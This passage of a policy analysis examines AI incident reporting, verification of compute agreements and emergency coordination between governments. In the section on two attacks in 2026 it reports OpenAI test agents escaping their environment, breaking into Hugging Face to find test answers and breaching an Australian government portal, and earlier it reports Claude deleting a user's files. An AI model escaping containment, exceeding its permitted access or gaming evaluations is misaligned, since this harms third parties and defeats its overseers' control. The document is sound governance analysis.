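The OECD's other system starts from events. An expert group defined the terms in a paper that the OECD (2024) published in May 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health,
- disruption of critical infrastructure,
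- violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights,
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a hospital AI system's recommendation of a fatal dose is a hazard if a nurse catches it, but an incident if the patient receives the dose and is harmed. Governments can still decide which incidents and hazards to address.

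The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor applies these definitions to the news almost entirely automatically. One of its simpler entries, dated 9 November 2026, records that Anthropic's Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, during a routine editing task. He later recovered the files.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how, as of 2025, a news story becomes an entry in the database. Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups coverage of the story into one event and tags it as being about AI. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and the event is given the most common label.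 Another model writes the title, summary and categories from three articles by highly ranked outlets, and checks whether the database already has the same event.

The OECD's *AIM* page lists Baude's case as an "incident" with economic harm to consumers. The entry omits the version of Claude, the exact instruction and whether the program asked for confirmation before deleting anything. An engineer would need these details to prevent a repeat, and Anthropic is more likely to have them than a newspaper. Readers also cannot tell whether this happened to one user or to thousands. The press probably wouldn't have reported the loss if it had involved an accountant's spreadsheets instead of a law professor's notes.

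The OECD monitor records more complicated events less accurately. An entry of 1 December combines two unrelated stories under the title "AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada". In Britain, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a test with safeguards switched off. In Canada, attackers using AI tools disrupted real government services. The monitor classified the combined entry as realized harm, partly because the models had gained "unauthorized access" to the simulated network, although testers had built it for them to attack. A separate entry for the same day covers what appears to be the same Canadian attack, so the database counts it twice.

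Entries' dates can also be misleading. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, but one entry about the breach is dated 10 November, when the press covered the government's plan for an AI regulator. Many hazards are not events in the ordinary sense. Recent examples include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast of a collapse in asset prices and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

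The monitor had about 18,935 entries on 12 November and 19,533 on 2 December, or roughly 30 new ones a day. The total includes duplicates, forecasts and lobbying, so it is a poor measure of how much harm AI causes. The OECD describes the tool as an automated monitor of "media discourse" and warns that it does not verify the articles. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the entries more cautiously, to track which of 14 themes get a growing or shrinking share of coverage.

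Human editors would catch the duplicates, but they would not remove the dependence on the press. The AI Incident Database (2026), a separate public collection, acknowledges that deepfake scams are prominent in its records because they are prominent in news reporting. It also stresses the need for sources in languages other than English, since scammers often impersonate people known only locally.

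The people involved in an incident would be a better source, and the OECD has designed a form for them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that regulators in Japan and Brazil, for example, could produce comparable records of the same kind of event. The OECD also plans to let outsiders submit incidents directly. It was still developing that process in September 2025, and in December 2026 the web page for its incident monitor still described the tool as a monitor of media coverage. Companies have no obligation to fill in the form, so they can choose not to report embarrassing incidents.

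### A legal duty to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The duty applies to foreign companies that put such models on the EU market, so it covers the main American developers. The Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's, but it has a higher threshold for some harms and excludes near misses.

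The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines that define "undue delay". A provider that follows the code sends a first report within two days of learning that its model may have been involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that have not signed the code must still report without undue delay, but the fixed deadlines don't apply to them.

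*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven design choices that can be used to compare such systems, including who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens after a report. The European reporting duty differs sharply from what the OECD runs on most of these choices.

| | Hiroshima reports | OECD incident monitor | EU serious-incident duty |
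|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the information | Organizations that volunteer | News outlets | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| How fast | Yearly | Days after press coverage | Two to 15 days under the code |
| Who checks it | Nobody, beyond completeness | Nobody | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model |
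| Penalty for not reporting | None | None | Fines |

A report to the AI Office does not automatically reach governments outside the EU. The Act allows the European Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality arrangement, but does not require it to tell them anything. A model that causes harm in France may be running in Kenya on the same day, and Kenyan officials may well learn of the problem from the press rather than from the Commission. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies would probably report less candidly if the AI Office published everything. Sharing reports in confidence with other regulators would discourage candour less.

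A legal duty to report incidents also doesn't guarantee compliance. Australian federal agencies must report significant cybersecurity incidents to the country's signals intelligence agency. According to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*, only 35% of agencies reported at least half of the incidents they observed in the 2024–25 financial year. Many of the unreported incidents may have been too minor to require a report, and government cybersecurity is only an analogy for AI. But an AI company has more to lose from admitting a failure than a public body, which has no shareholders.

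### Neither verification nor an alarm

Everything a company states in these systems starts as its own account of its conduct, and verifying it requires independent evidence. If a developer reports that it tests every model for hacking ability before release, a verifier would want the test logs and the release date, and might rerun some of the tests. The OECD does none of this. The AI Office has powers that could help it check an incident report, but it can ask about an incident only after learning that it happened.

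Recording past incidents is also different from warning about current ones. Under the OECD's published method, the monitor's software processes events from one to four days earlier, to give the press time to write about them, although the OECD says that it tracks incidents "in real time". Nobody is on duty to warn a government when an entry appears. The monitor suits studies of trends over several years, but it would be little use to a power company whose network an AI agent was attacking that afternoon. Even the EU's two-day deadline is slow for such an attack, and the report goes to a regulator rather than to the other possible victims.

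### Does publicity discipline companies?

The argument for publishing unverified reports is that publicity will partly substitute for inspection. Customers, investors and journalists would compare the reports, and companies with weak practices would lose business or reputation and so improve. A false public statement could also harm the company later. If this works, the OECD can influence developers without legal power over them.

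Customers can punish a company for a weak report only if they read it and can compare it with others. Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI, and about half had heard of the framework but didn't know it in detail. The first round of reports was also hard to compare, for the reasons already given. When researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring or ranking the reports, participating companies objected. Their objection is understandable, because a crude score could reward good writing over good practice, but ranking is also how publicity would hurt a company with poor safeguards.

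There is better evidence that reporting helps the companies themselves. Participants told Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that it had brought internal benefits, and Bogen and colleagues found that it can help a company clarify who is responsible for what and notice gaps. These are companies' own accounts, and the companies that volunteer probably already take the subject seriously. The benefit also seems to come from having to write the answers down, so companies would gain almost as much if the answers were never published.

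Public scrutiny may make reports less informative. Bogen and colleagues suggest that some developers under intense public attention gave less detail than they could have and referred readers to existing documents. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies in the first round emphasized EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. On this evidence, the reports are useful as a public record of what companies claim, but law seems to influence what companies do more than reporting does.

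### Rating

| Test | Company reports | Incident records |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | G7 request to the OECD | OECD programme, developed by an expert group |
| Reach | Most leading American developers, without Meta or xAI; no Chinese developers | News from around the world, but no regular reports from governments or companies |
| Product | 60 reports by the end of November 2026 | About 30 new entries a day |
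| Leverage | Voluntary, with delisting as the only sanction | None over companies or governments |

Existing bodies partly perform this function. They publish regularly, but the company reports are not independently verified and the incident records depend on press coverage. No body requires developers everywhere to report serious incidents, or passes those reports to the other countries where people use the same model. The EU requires such reports for its own market, and the OECD has a reporting form that other governments could adopt.

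## Verifying that commitments are kept

The company reports that the OECD publishes are unchecked. To go beyond them, governments would need the kind of evidence that inspectors gather under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. No international body gathers such evidence about AI, and most tools for finding out what a data centre is computing are still experimental.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe verification as a contest between a "Prover", who has to show that it is keeping a rule, and a "Verifier", who tests the claim. Under an international agreement, the Prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The work falls into five steps:

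- Declaration: the government reports its relevant sites and activities.
- Detection: the verifier looks for anything the government left out.
- Inspection: the verifier visits a site or examines its records and computers.
- Judgement: someone decides whether the evidence shows a violation.
- Referral: the case goes to a body that can impose consequences.

Baker and colleagues point out that a cheater will exploit the weakest point in the verification system. Thorough inspections of declared sites are therefore worth little if nobody searches for undeclared ones.

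### Who could do each step today

| Step | Mandate for AI | Staff | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The EU's AI Office, for the EU market only | AI Office officials | Forms and secure databases |
| Detection | No international body | National intelligence agencies and private researchers | Satellite images, power data, trade records |
| Inspection | No international body | Model testers at the AI safety institutes, but no data-centre inspectors | Chip counts, seals and cameras |
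| Judgement | No international body | None | No agreed rules for counting compute |
| Referral | UN Security Council, under its general powers | UN staff without AI inspectors | Sanctions, subject to veto |

The EU comes closest to having a system of declarations. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold of 10^26, from 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither rule required anyone to notify other countries.

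Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared data centres, but they work for their own governments and seldom publish their evidence. An international body could buy some of the evidence it needs, such as satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses such images to check what governments report about nuclear sites.

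Basic inspections would need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that if governments let inspectors in, they could immediately start counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites an earlier conclusion that inspections strong enough to defeat active deception are not yet feasible. The network of AI safety institutes cannot take on this verification, because its members mostly test models that developers volunteer.

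Judgement is the least developed step. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves open which decisions an AI institution should make and how. A body already exists to receive referrals, since any UN member can bring a dispute that threatens peace to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that even the nuclear and chemical agreements have been hard to enforce when relations between states were tense.

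According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has written a brief on how outsiders could check the way a developer trained and tested a frontier system. The brief does not give anyone the authority to make these checks.

### An illustration: notice of a very large training run

Suppose states agreed to give notice of any training run above 10^27 FLOP. No such agreement exists, but the threshold comes from the policy debate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and found two that would ban training above this level. Giving notice is a much milder requirement than a ban, so it is an easier test of what existing bodies could do.

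A developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40% of the peak:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

With a million chips the run would take 29 days, and with 10,000 it would take almost eight years.

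**Receiving the notice.** The EU's AI Office would already hear about such a run if the developer planned to sell the model in Europe, but it would have no duty to tell the US or Chinese government. The ITU could probably process the notices, since governments already notify it of the radio frequencies they use, but its members have not asked it to do this for AI. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but a training run that goes to plan is not an incident. Governments can also pass on only what they know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. The same applies to training runs.

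An undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 100 megawatts, and a private researcher could probably find it if nobody tried to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Large sites have distinctive cooling equipment.

Concealment makes the search much harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace most of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as this run needs. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they expect a site of 100,000 to be difficult to hide. A government could also link ten sites of 10,000 chips, and the run would still take about ten months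 if training across several sites works almost as well as training at one.

No international inspector could demand entry to a data centre. Even the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers over companies, cannot send people into one in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

No existing body has the job of ruling on disputes over whether a training run crossed an agreed compute threshold, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Suppose power records show that an undeclared cluster of 100,000 chips ran for 289 days. The host government replies that the developer got only 30% of the chips' peak speed, which gives 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, below the threshold. It might also claim that there were two separate runs, or that the chips were serving customers. The agreement would need rules for judging these claims. It would also have to specify numerical precision,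 because an H100 does about twice as many operations per second when it works with less precise numbers.

A lower threshold would make detection even harder. One of the eight proposals bans training above 10^24 FLOP. A thousand hidden chips could reach that in 29 days, and their air-cooling equipment would look like a hotel's or a supermarket's. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less compute, which creates pressure to lower thresholds. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors could check limits on the research itself. Few people can advance the frontier at present, and they need compute to test their ideas, so inspectors could monitor both the researchers and their compute use. If AI systems take over much of this research, monitoring the researchers will reveal less about it.

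### How the technical methods work

Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods and suggest how a government might evade each one. The table groups some of these methods and adds two from the later reports.

| Method | Readiness | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and heat images | In use for nuclear sites | Build underground or pump the heat into a lake |
| Power, customs and financial records | In use for other purposes | Put the data centre inside a power plant, use shell companies or rely on older chips |
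| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible with little preparation | Keep the team small and loyal |
| Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers | Basic checks possible now, with permission | Hide hardware or falsify logs |
| Confidential computing | Available on some chips and tried in a pilot | Break the chip's security |
| Taps and sensors attached to existing chips | Months to years of development | Disguise one computation as another |
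| Location tracking and reporting built into new chips | Years of development | Modify the chip or fake its location |

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. A reply takes longer the farther it has to travel, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can fake the location.

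Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. One proposed solution is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a ledger of all its chips' work. Inspectors re-run a sample of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust, and use power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total work. If the recorded jobs fill nearly all the available time, too little is left for a secret training run.

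The inspectors' margin of error has to be small. The run in the illustration takes about 694 million chip-hours. A country with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so inspectors who could not account for 8% of those hours might miss the whole run.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a cruder method, which limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The group could still run a model that answers users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently train a large model with thousands of other chips, because training requires chips to exchange updates constantly. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to any code.

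Other methods require a closer look at the computation, which developers will resist if it exposes their models. Confidential computing, a feature of some recent Nvidia chips, lets two parties inspect a program and then run it on data they keep secret from each other, revealing only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this. He thinks the technology is probably secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not have attackers like the United States or China in mind.

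Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger method of verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*. During training, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that identify data without revealing them. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. Computers there check that the data match the strings, run the agreed tests and release only the result. No such centre is known to exist.

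Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers could build devices for existing networks within months, whereas new chip features would take several years to design and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect cheaters to get around both kinds of hardware until research makes substantial progress. In the meantime, verifiers would depend largely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and nobody knows how well these would work against a determined government.

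These reports are not fully independent of each other. Miles Brundage is an author of both 2025 reports, and Aaron Scher worked on the one led by Harack as well as his own. The reports also agree that progress depends on political will. The five years start when governments make a serious effort, and one successful pilot with a single developer is much less than that.

### What arms-control inspectors may inspect

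The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these states declare their material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Many states have also accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to some undeclared places. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agreement on the same terms would give inspectors the least access in the two countries that matter most for AI.

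The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared weapons sites and factories that handle listed chemicals. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The nuclear-test-ban organization runs a worldwide network of stations that detect tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. It could also search up to 1,000 square kilometres after a suspicious event, but only once its treaty enters into force. The United States and China have signed that treaty but not ratified it.

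AI falls outside all three mandates, which cover particular materials, facilities or explosions. IAEA inspectors could check the fuel in a reactor that powers a data centre, but they would have no right to examine the data centre's servers. The chemical convention bans developing chemical weapons, with or without AI, but its inspectors examine chemicals and factories rather than models. The test-ban stations could not detect a training run. These organizations would need new authority from governments to inspect AI, and their current staff would need different skills.

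The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A laboratory can make a dangerous quantity of a pathogen with equipment that also makes vaccines, so an inspector may find nothing that proves a violation. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while a member. In the 1990s, members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and its own biological defence programme. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council.

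AI developers could raise a similar objection about their secrets. Large training runs should still be easier to verify than biological weapons, because they use a lot of electricity and require chips that few companies can make. That advantage will shrink if dangerous models can be trained with much less compute.

### Export controls and private auditors

Chip export controls are national restrictions on inputs, not a form of international verification. The United States added new restrictions in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* listed the controls among the main disagreements at that month's meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. China has not promised to obey these rules and has no right to check how the United States uses its own chips.

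Enforcing the controls could still help to develop verification methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks on where exported chips are and how they are used. Officials could inspect data centres by video, compare a buyer's declared use with its line of business, or audit how much compute a cloud company gives each customer. The paper treats export enforcement as a trial of methods for a later agreement. This makes technical sense, but Chinese officials may be reluctant to accept a tracking system in a treaty if they associate it with American export policy. They might be more willing if they gained something in return. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on whole countries, which would also let American companies sell more.

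The White House accord of September 2026 concerns companies' conduct rather than their chips, and includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor with good access could find out whether a company follows its own safety rules. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, no Chinese developer has signed it, and other governments have no right under it to see what the auditors find. The audits could be useful evidence internationally if the companies agreed to share the findings, for example with the network of AI safety institutes.

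### Whether the rule or the means of checking comes first

Critics of an AI inspectorate can object that it would have nothing to verify. No international agreement limits training runs or requires notice of them, and such an agreement looks unlikely soon. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the American and Chinese governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance in their talks.

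Baker and colleagues make the usual argument that governments may refuse to limit themselves because they cannot check whether their rivals do the same. A government that holds back alone weakens its own industry and may still be harmed by someone else's AI system. Harack and colleagues say new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.

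Governments sometimes make agreements that they cannot check, as they did with biological weapons. In November 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. As US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the agreement apparently has no provision for checking compliance. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as among the hardest to verify, and expect only limited improvement after five years of work. Governments risk little by making this kind of promise because a breach is so hard to detect. A limit on training runs would constrain them more, so they would have a stronger reason to demand proof of compliance.

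The objection is a convincing reason not to hire inspectors now, since they might train for the wrong rule, but a much weaker reason not to develop the tools. Governments may suddenly want an agreement after a serious accident or attack. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, both of which led to fairly quick international cooperation. If governments started the research only then, they might have to wait years for reliable checks on data centres. Before any agreement exists, engineers could test the tools on promises companies have already made, including those in the G7 code of conduct and the White House accord.

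Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools could leak secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. A device that lets a verifier switch off chips during a violation would also let a hostile government switch them off during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. This would reduce the danger of abuse, but it might let one party block a justified one.

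### Rating

| Test | International bodies | National and voluntary measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | None to verify AI commitments | Export laws, the EU's AI Act and the companies' White House pledge |
| Reach | The United States and China have accepted no common inspections | China is the target of export controls, and the accord covers only American companies |
| Product | No inspections or rulings | Export licences, notices to the EU and promised audits |
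| Leverage | No right to enter a data centre or demand its records | Refusal of chips, and fines in the EU |

No existing international body verifies that AI commitments are kept. Governments could fill part of this gap fairly quickly by agreeing to declare large computing clusters and let inspectors count the chips. Checking what those chips compute will take years of further research, and finding small, well-hidden clusters may remain impossible.

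## Coordinating the response to an AI emergency

Inspections can show whether a government or developer broke an agreement, but usually weeks or months later. Governments have hours or days to react to an emergency, which may begin without anyone breaking an agreement. In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government portal and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download. OpenAI had not intended either attack. No international body was responsible for warning other governments, and there is no sign that any did so.

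Emergency coordination has five stages:

- Detection: someone notices that something has happened and that an AI system was involved.
- Notification: whoever knows about it tells the governments that could be affected.
- Joint assessment: those governments work out what happened, how far it could spread and whether anyone intended it.
- Coordinated action: states and companies stop the harm, for example by shutting down a model, fixing the flaw it used or warning other likely victims.
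- Review: investigators find out what went wrong, and governments change the procedure.

Governments already do all this for disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents, though not always well.

### How the WHO handles an outbreak

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the most developed system, under its *International Health Regulations* (2005), which bind nearly every state. Each government names an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. When national officials receive a report of an urgent event, they have 48 hours to assess whether it seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If the event meets at least two of these criteria, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.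 It must report a few diseases, such as smallpox, even if they don't meet the criteria.

A government that reports an outbreak may lose tourists and export orders, so it has a reason to keep quiet. The regulations therefore let the WHO use other sources, such as press reports and information from other governments. The WHO can ask the government to confirm these reports, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may tell other countries what it knows.

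In a serious event, the WHO's director-general convenes an emergency committee of outside experts, hears its advice and decides whether to declare an international emergency. The director-general can then recommend measures such as screening travellers. These recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them, and governments may ignore them. Expert committees have reviewed how the regulations worked in major outbreaks.

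The response to Covid-19 fell short of the deadlines. The WHO's office in China found a public notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked for details the next day. Chinese officials supplied some on 3 January. The emergency committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January. Even so, the WHO knew which office to ask and everyone knew who would decide whether to declare an emergency, neither of which is true of an AI emergency.

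### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. On 26 September, IAEA members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force a month later. Both the United States and China have joined.

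The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and endanger people in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. As further information becomes available, such as the probable cause, the weather and radiation measurements, it must supply that too. Governments and the IAEA keep contact points available at all times.

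A companion treaty, adopted the same day, covers emergency assistance. Governments tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend, and the IAEA matches these offers with requests. Its largest exercises, held every few years, simulate a severe accident. Until the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA mainly passed on what the affected government reported. Its members then asked it to also analyse this information and forecast how an accident might develop.

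Five months is fast for a treaty, but the negotiators had advantages that negotiators of an AI treaty would lack. The IAEA already existed, and they could build on the guidelines it had published in 1985 on reporting such accidents. Foreign laboratories can also measure radiation without the operator's help. Foreign governments have no comparable instrument for detecting an AI agent inside a computer network, let alone identifying which company's agent it is.

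The nuclear system also has a military exception. States may report accidents involving nuclear weapons, but the convention does not require them to. Governments would probably insist on a similar exception for military AI, which would exempt some of the most dangerous incidents from mandatory reporting.

### Two attacks in the summer of 2026

The Australian case involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health statistics. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the portal during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records.

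In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had weakened their usual refusals for the test. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Rogoff writes in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that the breach went unnoticed for days and apparently spread to a second company.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
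|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Who noticed it | OpenAI, in August | Hugging Face, which contained the attack |
| When OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | August | 20 July |
| Who was told, and when | The Australian government on 10 September, the public about two weeks later | The public, on 16 July about the attack and on 21 July about OpenAI's part in it |
| Role of any international body | None known | None known |

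The Australian government learned of an attack on its own portal 84 days after it happened. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI's failure to discover the breach until August. That explains most of the delay. Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the breach and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A duty to notify would have shortened only the second period. The WHO's 24-hour notification deadline also starts when an event is assessed, not when it occurs, so the same rule would have left the government uninformed for at least six weeks.

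Earlier detection would have required OpenAI to better monitor what its agents did, or the Australian government to better monitor who was using its portal. An international body could set expectations for such monitoring but could hardly do it itself. It could help more once someone has found an attack, by asking other governments and companies to look for the same signs in their own records.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to complain. He had to go to the company because there was no established procedure between governments. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of AI safety institutes, but the network develops tests and has no alert system. Under the EU's duty to report serious incidents, Brussels would at most have received a report.

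Hugging Face noticed its attack much sooner but had difficulty finding out who was behind it. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that the company had detected and contained an AI agent before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. From 16 to 21 July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked a major company but not whose agent it was. The delay did little harm because both companies are American and cooperated. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have had to decide in the meantime whether the United States was attacking them.

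The case also came closest to being reviewed. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The investigation was thorough by industry standards, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it. A developer that didn't want to disclose the incident could have refused, and no government outside the United States would have had a say in that decision.

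### What response teams can do

When hackers break into a hospital or a ministry, the victim often calls a computer emergency response team. Many countries have a national team, and large companies and universities run their own. The team helps the victim remove the intruder and collects technical traces of the attack. It also asks teams elsewhere to disconnect computers that the attacker is using, and teams in different countries work together in these ways every day.

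Many of these teams belong to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), founded in 1990. FIRST gives them a directory of people they can trust, meetings where they get to know each other, and common rules for handling sensitive messages. Senders mark each message with a colour to show how widely recipients may share it. FIRST does not command the teams or decide whether an attack is an international emergency.

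The response teams would be useful if an AI emergency were a cyberattack. If OpenAI's security staff had called Australia's national team on the day they discovered the Medicare breach, the government would have known up to 40 days earlier. The teams could also have passed technical traces from Hugging Face to other likely victims. FIRST is the most practical of the existing substitutes because none of this requires a new treaty.

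Coverage is very uneven, however. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* counts about 500 teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have no team in that count. A ministry in one of these countries may run the same AI agents as a ministry in Canada but have nobody to call when one goes wrong. Politics can shrink the network further, as when FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

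Response teams can block an agent's connection to a particular network, but only the developer or the company hosting the model can stop it from running. Some AI emergencies might also involve no hacking, such as a model giving many people usable help with a pathogen, or trading agents setting off a financial market collapse. Health authorities or financial regulators would have to respond to these, and FIRST does not connect them.

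The UN has a simpler tool for governments, a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024, and more than a hundred states have joined. A government could use it to find the right person to call in another country, but participation is voluntary and no one is obliged to make the call.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council describing the channel in almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the State Council wrote "AI". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Separately, they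 agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

News of the Medicare breach broke on the second day of Xi's visit. In *US v China*, Alpert takes it as a sign that AI systems could commit hostile acts that no politician had decided on. Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI told Channel 4 News that each side needs a way to convince the other that its AI agents acted on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing feared that low trust would make such an event more dangerous, because nobody would know whether it was a fault or a deliberate act.

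#### What the leaders settled at Shenzhen

Expectations rose before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

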